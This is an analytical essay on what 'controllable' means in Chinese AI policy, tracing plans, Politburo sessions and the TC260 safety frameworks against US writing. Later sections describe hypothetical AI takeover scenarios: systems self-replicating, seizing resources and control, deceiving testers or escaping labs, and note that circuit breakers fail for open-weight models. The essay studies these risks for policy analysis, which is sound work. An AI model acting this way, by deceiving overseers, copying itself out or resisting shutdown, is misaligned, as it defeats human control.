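# Controllability and AI power in Chinese official thinking, compared with US writing

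## What "controllable" means in Chinese policy and how to read the texts

Since at least 2018, Chinese leaders have called for artificial intelligence to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The last word, kekong (可控), appears in Xi Jinping's speeches, government plans, technical standards and newspaper commentary. It combines "can" and "control", and doesn't specify who controls what.

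Suppose two governments both want to lead the world in AI. The first believes that whoever builds the most capable system first gains the most power, and that engineers can solve problems of control afterwards. The second believes that an AI it cannot control is no gain, however capable. Both fund laboratories and buy chips, so they look much alike from outside. But if a rival rushes out a powerful system that it cannot steer, the first government concludes that it is losing and speeds up. The second has much less reason to speed up, though it may still fear an accident that spills across borders. How China competes therefore depends a good deal on whether its officials hold the second belief or only use words that resemble it.

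### Four senses of kekong

In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a July 2026 forum run by the Stanford translation project DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called controllability a constant theme of Chinese AI policy. Arcesati added that "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A fourth sense is human control over the AI system itself. Each sense appears in an official text with a known date, though some examples are clearer than others.

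Independence from foreign suppliers has its own fixed phrase, "independent and controllable" (zizhu kekong, 自主可控). Xi used it in April 2025 at a Politburo study session, where the Party's top leaders hear an expert and Xi sets out the official line. He said China should master high-end chips and basic software and build an independent and controllable system of AI hardware and software. DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* explains "independent" here as free from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies* traces the idea to a 2006 plan in which the State Council, China's cabinet, argued that money could not buy real core technologies and treated home-grown ones as a prerequisite for sovereign control of the economy.

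Controllable technology need not be Chinese, however. Xi has argued for adopting foreign technology only where it is "controllable", according to Brookings' *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (2021), which implies that some of it could be. What would make it so? The most exact answer comes from a national standard for information technology products, SAMR's *Information Security Technology* (2018), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation. Its drafters defined "controllability for security" (安全可控) through three rights of the user:

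- control over data, so that a supplier does not collect the user's data without authorization;
- control over the product, so that a supplier does not operate it remotely without authorization;
- control over the choice of product, so that a supplier does not exploit the user's dependence by cutting off supply, forcing updates or withholding support.

This is the network-security sense, which partly overlaps with independence because evaluators also score the supplier's ability to keep delivering. The danger is that a vendor could use a back door or its control over supply. This sense does not cover how an intelligent system might behave of its own accord. Xi used the same four characters in an instruction for a national cybersecurity publicity week, asking officials to give "secure and controllable" equal weight with open innovation. The instruction appears in Sichuan University's *党的十八大以来习近平总书记关于网信工作的重要论述选编*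 (2019), a campus collection of Xi's statements on internet policy.

"Controllable" (kekong) is hardest to pin down as a term when the subject is Party control of content. In a September 2018 essay on managing online opinion, Zhuang Rongwen, the new head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote that "keeping things under control is the last word", as translated in DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018). The CAC is the main regulator of AI and online content. The Chinese slogan uses 管得住 (roughly "able to keep a grip on"), which is more colloquial than kekong, and in rules for AI the same demand tends to appear under anquan, the word for safety and security. Xi was still pursuing this aim in November 2025, when he gave a whole Politburo session to governing the online environment. The translators' note to *Strengthen the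 Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says Xi seemed to view AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

The clearest early definition of "controllable" in the sense of human control over an AI system comes from ethical norms published in September 2021 by an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Under the heading "controllability and trustworthiness", the committee wrote that people must have full power of decision, the right to refuse an AI service or withdraw from it, and the right to terminate the system's operation at any time (CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021). It ended by demanding that AI be "always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October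 2023 repeated that demand almost word for word.

One speech can use "controllable" (kekong) in more than one sense. At the April 2025 session, Xi asked for "independent and controllable" chips and software and, separately, for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". A reader who searches the summary for kekong will find both and may count them as one policy.

The three-part phrase has kept its wording, but at least some speakers have changed what they mean by it, so the date of a text matters nearly as much as its vocabulary. Sheehan (2024) judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that when senior leaders used the phrase in earlier years, the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over AI, with little interest in the technical safety of the systems. By late 2025, the state newspaper China Daily was reporting a comment by the cybersecurity professor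 Hong Yanqing that tied the same three words to guarding against runaway AI that could threaten human survival. In July 2026, Xi spoke publicly of AI and "loss of control" (shikong, 失控).

To tell which sense of "controllable" is meant, it helps to ask who or what the writer fears losing control to. If it is a foreign supplier, the word means independence. If it is an intruder or a prying vendor, the word refers to network security, and if it is a citizen speaking in public, it refers to control of content. The text bears directly on the two governments in the example above only if the writer fears losing control to the machine itself.

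### Safety or security

Anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for accidents and malfunctions and "security" for attacks by an adversary, but a Chinese official can write anquan without specifying which is meant. Sheehan notes that in discussions of AI, this blurs the distinctions between extreme risks from advanced systems, the cybersecurity of models and the policing of politically sensitive content. State security also includes political security, which in the Party's usage extends to the survival of its own rule, according to the glossary Decoding China.

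A translator's choice can therefore make policy seem to change when it has not. The same three-part phrase appeared in Xi's 2018 and 2025 Politburo sessions on AI. DigiChina translated it as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, but contributors to its 2025 forum wrote "safe" instead of "secure". Someone reading only the English could conclude that Chinese leaders' worries had shifted from hackers to the technology itself. The editor pointed out the problem in a note, but few people who quote the phrase will see the note.

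The national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025 has the same problem in its title. The English word is "security" on the official cover of SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), but "safety" in CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*. An English reader would not guess the standard's contents from either word. In a note to the 2024 draft, also translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translators said the draft addressed some cybersecurity concerns but was mainly meant to stop AI systems from generating content the Party finds objectionable. The final version lists 31 main risks, and the China Media Project reported that violations of "core socialist values" are at the top.

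Readers can also make the opposite mistake. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) describes people worrying about the "security issues" of AI in a passage that goes on to mention Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. An English writer would naturally have written "safety" there, so someone reading the translation quickly can miss that the concern is about the machines themselves.

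The word's meaning has to be worked out from context, which doesn't always settle it. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a gathering of top leaders that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called for oversight of AI anquan. The official English version reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appeared in a passage on public security and disaster response, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and directly after a line on cybersecurity. Content produced by generative AI was covered in a different section. From this placement, Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though which threats remained unclear.

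Alex Colville of the China Media Project distrusts such readings, arguing that Western researchers have imagined a convergence on AI safety and that Chinese standards put the regime's political security first. The two analysts are partly discussing different documents. Anquan can mean one thing in a plenum clause about disasters and another in a CAC standard about chatbots, so its meaning in one text does not establish its meaning in the other.

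### Which texts carry the most authority

Xi's own speeches carry the most authority, because every other official has to work within them, but their full texts can be hard to obtain. An update to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Gives Speech at Cybersecurity and Informatization Work Conference* (2016) records that his April 2016 speech on the internet first came out as a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, and only later in full. The authorities released no full text of his April 2018 speech on the same subject, and the English summaries in state media gave little detail compared with Xinhua's Chinese one, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping’s April 20 Speech* (2018). State media promoted an August 2013 speech to propaganda officials as important without revealing its detailed contents, as The China Story's *Destiny’s Mixed Metaphors* recounts, and the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP later found remarks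 from it in an official book of excerpts.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing for DigiChina, described Politburo study sessions as a way for Xi to signal preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The wording of the session summaries is therefore deliberate, but an omission proves little about what the leaders think. The 2025 summary did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across the full range of cognitive work. Helen Toner of CSET took this as a sign that the leaders did not want to emphasize such topics to an outside audience, and perhaps did not emphasize them in their own thinking either, though outsiders cannot confirm the latter.

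Central Committee decisions and State Council plans carry the authority of the whole leadership and set tasks for ministries, but they are vague, which limits their value as evidence. After the Third Plenum, two texts explained the same clause differently. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a commentary in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for technology to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

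Regulators' rules and standards rank lower politically but are much better sources of definitions, because companies have to know what to do. According to the China Media Project, a firm must file a chatbot with the CAC and meet the agency's standards before launching it in China. Some documents at this level are not binding, however. The 2021 ethical norms define human control more clearly than any leader had, but CSET notes that the committee specified no means of enforcement or punishments. A standards body's framework may also mostly reflect the views of specialists. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the September 2025 AI safety framework as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks.

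Party newspapers and journals are designed to serve the leadership. In February 2016 Xi told Party-led media that they must guide public opinion and above all be "politically sound", in remarks published in English as *The Media Should Be Politically Sound* (2025). An article in these outlets shows what line the Party permits or wants, and its weight depends on who wrote it. *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace* (Triolo, Webster and colleagues, 2017) treated one essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, as authoritative because its authors belonged to a study group inside the CAC and were synthesizing Xi's statements. A professor's column in the same journal would deserve less weight.

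Military journals require extra caution. Officers and defence scholars write under censorship and secrecy, so their articles show what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) lets its members argue in public. They reveal little about the PLA's orders, doctrine or the real state of its weapons. When several authors disagree in print, the leadership has probably not settled the question.

Individual scholars have the least formal authority, but more influence than that suggests. Not all policy comes from Xi, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out, and academics fill the government's advisory bodies. The computer scientist Wen Gao, who has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risks from AGI. Zhuang's 2018 essay told officials to control information that rejects the Party's leadership or distorts its leaders' thoughts, so when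 a professor agrees with Xi in print, we learn almost nothing about the professor's private beliefs. We learn more when a professor goes further than Xi and describes a danger that the leaders have not named. Because of censorship, the absence of Chinese authors who publicly say Xi is wrong about control is not evidence of consensus.

### Paired goal, limit, condition of advantage

Once the sense of "controllable" is clear, the next question is how the word functions in the sentence. The three invented examples below all use the human-control sense.

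"We will speed up the development of AI and ensure that it is controllable" is a paired goal, meaning that the speaker names control alongside development without saying how one affects the other. The first half would mean the same without the second, so a minister who believes that only speed matters could still say the whole sentence.

The statement "AI must develop only as far as people can control it" sets a limit on development, which a developer could break. The speaker leaves open whether breaking it would bring an advantage, so a government that accepts such a limit may still fear a rival that ignores it.

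"An AI system that a country cannot control adds nothing to that country's power" is a condition of advantage, because it makes the gain in power depend on control. Only someone who believes a claim like this has reason to think a rival's uncontrolled system gives it no lead.

A single sentence quoted out of context can mislead. A 2023 CAC book on Xi's thinking about the internet has a chapter on cybersecurity, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has translated as *General Secretary Xi Jinping’s Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China*. The chapter quotes Xi as saying that "security is the prerequisite for development". Read alone, that looks like at least a limit and possibly a condition. But Xi's next clause makes development the guarantor of security, and the chapter concludes that both deserve equal emphasis, then soon afterwards says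 that "failure to develop is the greatest insecurity". The passage as a whole sets a paired goal, with some extra weight on development. The same balance is standard doctrine. Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integrated Planning of Development and Security* reports that a 2022 Party manual likened development and security to the two wings of a bird or the two wheels of a cart.

Party writers can state a strict condition when they want to. In the 2017 *Qiushi* essay, the CAC's study group wrote that if the Party could not get over the hurdle of the internet, it could not stay in power for the long term. CCP Watch (2018) gives the sentence in both languages. But the sentence is about the Party's survival and its control of the internet, so it isn't evidence about AI and national power.

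This is why readers have to establish what "controllable" means in a text before applying the test. Suppose a government believes that "without controllable AI there is no national strength". If "controllable" means that people can stop the system, this belief gives the government a reason to be patient, but if it means that no foreigner can cut off the chips, the belief gives it a reason to hurry, because it remains weak for as long as it depends on foreign suppliers.

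### Comparing like with like

The same test applies to US texts, and mismatching the speakers is the easiest way to get a false result. Comparing a ceremonial speech by Xi with a Pentagon memo on buying software makes China look cautious and the United States reckless. Comparing a PLA article on autonomous weapons with an American professor's essay on extinction gives the opposite impression. In both countries, leaders talk about humanity and responsibility while defence officials talk about winning. A fair comparison therefore matches leaders with leaders, defence texts with defence texts, and scholars with scholars, all from roughly the same period. Where possible, it also matches audiences, since a speech to foreign guests and an instruction to ministries serve different purposes.

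Even well-matched Chinese and American texts are not fully comparable. American scholars can attack the president's AI policy in print, so their agreement with it is better evidence of their own views than a Chinese scholar's agreement with Xi. Sheehan observes that senior academics often have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States, where technology executives tend to dominate the debate. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape the debate in their country. An American chief executive who writes about racing China therefore has few real counterparts there, and the executive's views should not be read as the US government's either.

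## National plans and Politburo sessions, 2017 to 2026

The State Council set China's main goals for AI in two plans, from 2017 and 2025, and Xi Jinping added instructions at Politburo study sessions in 2018, April 2025 and January 2026. Some form of the control phrase appears in all of these texts except the one from the January 2026 session. None of them makes human control over AI a condition of national power. In April 2025, Xi instead named scientific breakthroughs as a condition for gaining an advantage in AI.

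### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China's AI theory, technology and applications would "reach a world-leading level overall" (总体达到世界领先水平) by 2030, and the country would be the world's main center of AI innovation. The targets for that year included a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. The State Council also wanted 先发优势, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders as "first-mover advantage", and acknowledged that China was behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

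The control phrase first appears after paragraphs on international competition, economic growth and public services. The plan calls for China to develop AI vigorously while taking the risks seriously and ensuring "safe, reliable and controllable development" (安全、可靠、可控发展). The risks listed just before the phrase are to jobs, law and social ethics, privacy and international norms, so the drafters were probably not thinking of a machine that nobody can stop.

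A later sentence about the overall approach came closest to linking leadership with control. It called for China to lead in theory, "occupy the commanding heights" (占领制高点) in technology, and be "safe and controllable" (安全可控) in applications. These are parallel aims for different stages of the work. The sentence doesn't make the commanding heights depend on control and, if anything, leaves control until AI reaches its users.

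In a passage on supervision, the plan also calls for keeping AI development "within a safe and controllable range" (规制在安全可控范围内). It gives no threshold from which a laboratory could work out when to stop, and the same sentence directs officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

The only hint of worry about the machines themselves is a call for international research on 机器人异化, or "robot alienation" in DigiChina's translation. This may mean robots becoming hostile to people, but the document doesn't explain the term.

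### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

At the October 2018 session, Xi called faster AI development "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official summary. He also wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", which is what "controllable" means in the sense of independence, though he didn't use the word there. The control phrase came far from the passage on competition, in the last paragraph, which covers livelihoods and social governance. It followed smart cities and public security, and Xi paired it with protecting the people's interests and national security.

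At the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, Xi repeated his 2018 call for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". The 2018 session was about the state and trends of AI development, while the 2025 one was about strengthening both development and supervision. The 2025 readout had a separate paragraph on control, second to last, in which Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented" and asked for laws, ethical standards and systems for monitoring technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that documents at this level often give safety only a sentence or two.

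An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk thought Xi's remarks resembled documents that the new China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated at the Paris AI summit that February. One of the association's aims was to set early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The resemblance makes it more likely that the leaders had such dangers in mind, but Xi named no scenario, and monitoring and emergency plans are also needed for more ordinary hazards, such as those at a chemical plant.

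In the sentence about advantage, three paragraphs earlier, Xi said China "must" make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "take the lead and gain an advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势) in AI, as translated in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025). Xi's drafters were clearly able to present something as a condition of advantage, and here they presented scientific breakthroughs that way.

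"Controllable" appears in that paragraph only in the supply-chain phrase "independent and controllable" (自主可控). English versions can obscure the supply-chain meaning. CSIS uses "autonomous, controllable", and CSET's version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) uses "autonomously controllable". A reader who knows AI but not Chinese policy could easily think these phrases refer to autonomous machines under human control.

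The same summary contains a weaker link between governance and power. Xi wanted China to "firmly grasp the initiative" in both AI development and AI governance, and went on to speak of helping countries in the Global South and agreeing on international standards. The ChinaTalk contributor took this to mean that Beijing sees governance partly as another field of international competition. If so, writing the rules would be a source of influence, which is a different claim from saying that an AI system nobody can control is worthless to the state that owns it.

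### January 2026: what the summary left out

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", which include quantum computing, fusion energy and AI in physical machines. In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asked officials only to "guard against related risks". In the full text of the speech, he listed "technology going out of control" (技术失控), ethical lapses and the abuse of data as new kinds of risk that officials should prepare for, and repeated the April 2025 formula about monitoring, warning and emergency response. The full text was in circulation by June 2026, including on the website of Northwest A&F University.

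The summary may have left out Xi's remark on danger only for lack of space, and not to hide the leaders' fears from the public for a few months. Its editors also shortened the passages on competition, cutting a call for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to break foreign chokeholds on key technologies and a boast that China's overall competitiveness in these industries was now in the world's first tier. Xi was also speaking of all future industries together, so the remark is weaker evidence about AI than the same words in a speech on AI would be.

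Neither version contains the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", so anyone searching these texts for *kekong* ("controllable") would miss the speech in which Xi came closest to naming a loss of control.

Xi also told officials in January to "grasp the pace of development" (把握发展节奏). His reasons for this apparent restraint had little to do with safety. Planners were to weigh national needs, the maturity of each technology and the resources available, start with the easier and nearer projects, and stop local governments from chasing trends and wasting money. The goal in the closing passage is an industry that is both free to move and well managed, which again pairs two aims.

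### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

CSET's translators describe the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 as a policy to speed up AI adoption in virtually every industry and part of society (State Council, 2025). Under the plan, more than 70 percent of the relevant users should have new-generation smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

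In the Chinese text, "safe and controllable" (安全可控) comes last of five guiding principles, after forward planning, systematic deployment, different policies for different sectors, and openness and sharing. Control is still more prominent than in the 2017 plan, whose four basic principles (technological leadership, systematic deployment, a leading role for the market, and open source) did not include it. By 2025 it had moved into the statement of general approach, though in a shorter form that drops "reliable". The accompanying measures are familiar regulatory tools. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* (2025) highlights new AI legislation, better procedures for security assessment and filing, and flexible, tiered oversight.

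The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In his January speech Xi listed six fields that the Party's Central Committee had proposed as new sources of growth for the period. Embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines, is the one most plainly about AI. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a follow-up to AI Plus that CSET has translated, calls for both a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and stronger safety and security governance.

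Local plans show what officials are likely to do with such instructions. In July 2026 the city of Chongqing published an AI development plan for 2026 to 2030 that lists "safe and controllable" last among six aims. Its paragraph of goals for 2030 includes a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan, the same 90 percent adoption rate as the national plan, and, for safety, a governance system that is "basically" complete. Officials would be easier to hold to the adoption target than to the safety goal, because almost any set of rules could pass as basically complete.

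### Does Beijing want AGI?

These plans describe AI power mostly in economic terms, as higher productivity, upgraded industries and independence from foreign suppliers. They also cover national defense, and the 2017 plan includes using AI to support military command and equipment. But their targets are for industrial output and adoption, not for building AGI.

Specialists disagree about what the April 2025 session means for AGI. In DigiChina's forum on the session, the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China believes it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption, without racing to AGI. Part of Loke's evidence is that after ChatGPT the government worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data, rather than putting key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Paul Triolo concluded from the same summary that a contest for AI supremacy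 is under way. In Triolo's account, Chinese leaders increasingly sense that the United States means to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage, and they see falling behind as close to an existential threat.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a model that can draft a letter, translate a contract and write code without matching people in every area. The term alone therefore doesn't show whether an official means AGI. A mayor who promises to support 通用人工智能 may only want local companies to build chatbots. The 2017 plan uses the term once, in a box of research topics that includes mathematical models and theories for it. Either translation would fit there, and listing something as a research topic falls far short of making it a national goal.

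The same plan shows interest in human-level performance, in a form that keeps people involved. It calls for "hybrid-augmented intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). "Hybrid" refers to people and machines working together, and the matching research list begins with systems that keep a human in the loop. Without that context, the sentence sounds like a call for AGI or more, and it could be cited as evidence that Beijing has long had higher ambitions.

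Xi did not mention AGI in the January 2026 speech or in April 2025, but these omissions are hard to interpret. The ChinaTalk contributor found the April signal ambiguous because the focus on applications counts against a single technological goal, but a push for general intelligence would also need central planning of computing power.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI, provided that whatever ends up being called AGI is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Her view fits the texts better than a plain yes or no, and it contradicts the assumption that the Party would never allow AGI because it could not control it. If Costigan is right, Beijing would not refuse AGI, though it is not organizing its policy around it. The plans therefore give some reason to doubt that China is in an all-out race, but they do not rule out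 its joining one if its leaders came to believe, as Triolo suggests they may, that the winner takes everything.

### Control for adoption and control for AGI

The answer matters for control because the two aims go wrong in different ways. If ten thousand hospitals use an AI tool to read scans, some will get bad results, and the harm will usually be local and visible. Regulators can test the tool before sale, require a doctor to check its findings, collect error reports and order a hospital to switch it off. They can also learn from the first accidents. The plans mostly provide filing, labeling and sector-by-sector rules, which suit this kind of problem.

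An attempt to build AGI concentrates the danger in a few laboratories, possibly before any product exists. A model might deceive its testers or copy itself out of the company's computers during development, so a regulator who first sees it when the company files for public release would be too late. The first failure might also be too large to learn from. Control here means testing for dangerous abilities during training, limiting what the model can access, and agreeing beforehand which results would make the developers stop. The April 2025 call for monitoring and early warning could grow into such a system, but nothing in the summary commits anyone to it.

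The two problems are partly linked, because widespread adoption of AI can worsen both. AI Plus counts agents toward its adoption targets, and if most of the economy runs on agents, small failures can spread from one system to another. Adoption on that scale also makes a country more dependent on chips and software, which gives officials more reason to want AI that is "controllable" in the supply-chain sense.

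Speed also matters less to a government that wants AI throughout its economy, because it can adopt a technique some months after a rival invents it and still collect most of the benefit. Such a government has a practical reason to care about control, since hospitals and factories won't keep using tools they can't trust. A planner could argue from this that control is necessary for AI power, because a country gains power from AI only by adopting it and won't adopt AI it can't control. The 2017 drafters and Xi's speechwriters had all the parts of that argument but did not put them together.

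### Growth when behind, control when strong

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argue that Chinese leaders prioritize technology-driven growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert control when they feel strong. Economic conditions usually reinforce this pattern, because a booming economy can absorb a crackdown. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

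| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some areas, such as facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
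| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI, delay to a general AI law |
| From early 2025 | Back at the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down almost half in early 2025 | Unsettled |

Their best evidence is the generative AI regulation of 2023. In April the CAC published a draft that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars objected in print, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed it second, after the CAC, and in the Chinese system the order of signatures indicates influence. Such a quick retreat is hard to explain without the shock of ChatGPT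 and the weak economy.

The start of the crackdown fits less well. Singer and Sheehan date the turn to control from early 2020, but growth that year was only 2.3 percent, so a strong economy can't explain why the crackdown began, though it may explain why it continued. Regulators also had a simpler motive. By then, as Singer and Sheehan point out, hundreds of millions of people were getting their news and entertainment through recommendation algorithms, and governments tend to regulate a technology once it is widely used, however confident they feel. With only three completed periods, it is hard to separate these causes.

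Since 2025 the theory has made no clear prediction, as Singer and Sheehan acknowledge, because confidence is up but the economy is weak. They found signs of tightening: mandatory labels on AI-generated content, officials screening DeepSeek's investors, and reports that some of its employees had surrendered their passports. A month after they published, the State Council issued AI Plus with its 90 percent target. The theory is compatible with both the tightening and AI Plus, which is a weakness. Xi's statements are also hard to classify as "behind" or "strong". In April 2025 he praised a leap in China's AI strength and, in almost the next sentence, told officials to face up to the gaps.

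Most of the "control" in this cycle is control of content, companies and data, which makes the cycle a poor guide to human control of AI. Concern about losing control of AI grew during the catch-up years, when the theory would predict less of it. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, Chinese representatives went to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the next month, and the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024. Singer and Sheehan add that senior academics close to the government began to speak of catastrophic risks in this period, although progress was slow and mostly confined to experts. If human control did follow the cycle, a growing American lead would push Beijing to drop its safeguards. The catch-up years are a weak test of this, because a government that is behind gives up little by talking about risk, and because Chinese companies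 had wide latitude to set their own policies on the most extreme risks, so Beijing had few safeguards of that kind to relax.

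## Safety frameworks and rules for AI agents

In September 2024, two months after the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, a Chinese standards committee published a scenario in which an AI tries to take control from people. Regulators have since expanded the scenario and issued guidelines for AI agents. But the tests that a chatbot must pass before its launch in China cover the content it produces, with political content listed first, and not loss of control.

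Most of these texts come from the CAC or bodies under it. These bodies include CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response center, and the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts many of China's technical standards for AI.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Not binding |
| April 2025 | Safety requirements for generative AI services | State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration | Recommended standard, but companies must meet it to launch a chatbot |
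| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | Not binding |
| May 2026 | Implementation opinions on AI agents | CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry | Sets tasks for officials, with no fines for developers |
| July 2026 | Global cooperation initiative on AI agents | CAC with other parties | Not binding |

### The scenario of 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes, in one sentence, a scenario in which an AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and attempts to seize control from humans. It gives no example, date or probability. Most of the steps are connected. A program that can obtain computing power can use it to run copies of itself, and once those copies are running on other machines, switching off the original no longer stops the program. Self-awareness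 is the exception, since a program could take all the other steps without any inner experience.

TC260 put this scenario last among the ethical risks of AI, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional views on employment, fertility and education. A table at the end of the framework matches every risk with technical countermeasures. The only one listed for this scenario is efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. This doesn't fit the danger very well, because an emergency switch lets a hospital turn off its own system but wouldn't help against a model that has copied itself out of a laboratory.

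Other parts of the framework address control more directly. TC260 asked developers for reliable alignment algorithms, meaning techniques that make an AI pursue the aims people intend. It asked users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. It also proposed that officials register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" and require them to have safeguards from the research stage onward. Such a register could help the government notice a dangerous model early, but TC260 didn't specify the threshold.

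Control has several meanings even within this document. "Loss of control" also appears in a passage on finance, energy and traffic, where it means a breakdown after improper use or an outside attack. In a passage on supply chains, the drafters worry about foreign governments cutting off chips and software. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies center at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of loss of control for AI, so it uses the ordinary meaning, which covers both things that stop working as people wish and people who lose the ability to manage them. Under that definition, a broken traffic system and an AI that resists shutdown would both count as loss of control.

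### What version 2.0 added

Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that in September 2025 the drafters added a warning about sudden "leaps" in AI's intelligence, beyond anyone's expectation. After such a leap, they wrote, AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Regulators might have no small failures to learn from first, so they would need working controls beforehand. In the preface, the drafters explained the update by citing breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including models with much stronger reasoning and small open-source models that almost anyone could run.

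Version 2.0 also adds a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The first item in an appendix on trustworthy AI is human control, which requires people to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also points to a new countermeasure for extreme situations, "circuit breakers and one-click control".

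A circuit breaker only works on a system that its operator can reach. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and they cannot switch off the copies that other people download and run. According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from such models. But for flaws that spread from these models, it recommends only stronger assessment of the flaws, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. This leaves the circuit breaker, the framework's main safeguard against loss of control, weakest for the kind of model in which China specializes.

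The drafters also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists three factors that set the level: where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Intelligence could matter a good deal for loss of control, because a very capable model might get a high risk level before anyone used it for anything sensitive.

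Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called version 2.0 a "major leap", arguing that the core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. But Wang was writing on the CAC's website, where a harsh review was unlikely. Sheehan and Singer are more cautious, counting nearly thirty risks in the document and noting that the Party's priorities among them are unclear, while control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far.

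One of the thirty is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This refers to terrorists learning from an AI how to build a weapon, in which case the AI is doing what its user asks. Someone counting mentions of loss of control in version 2.0 would therefore have to exclude it.

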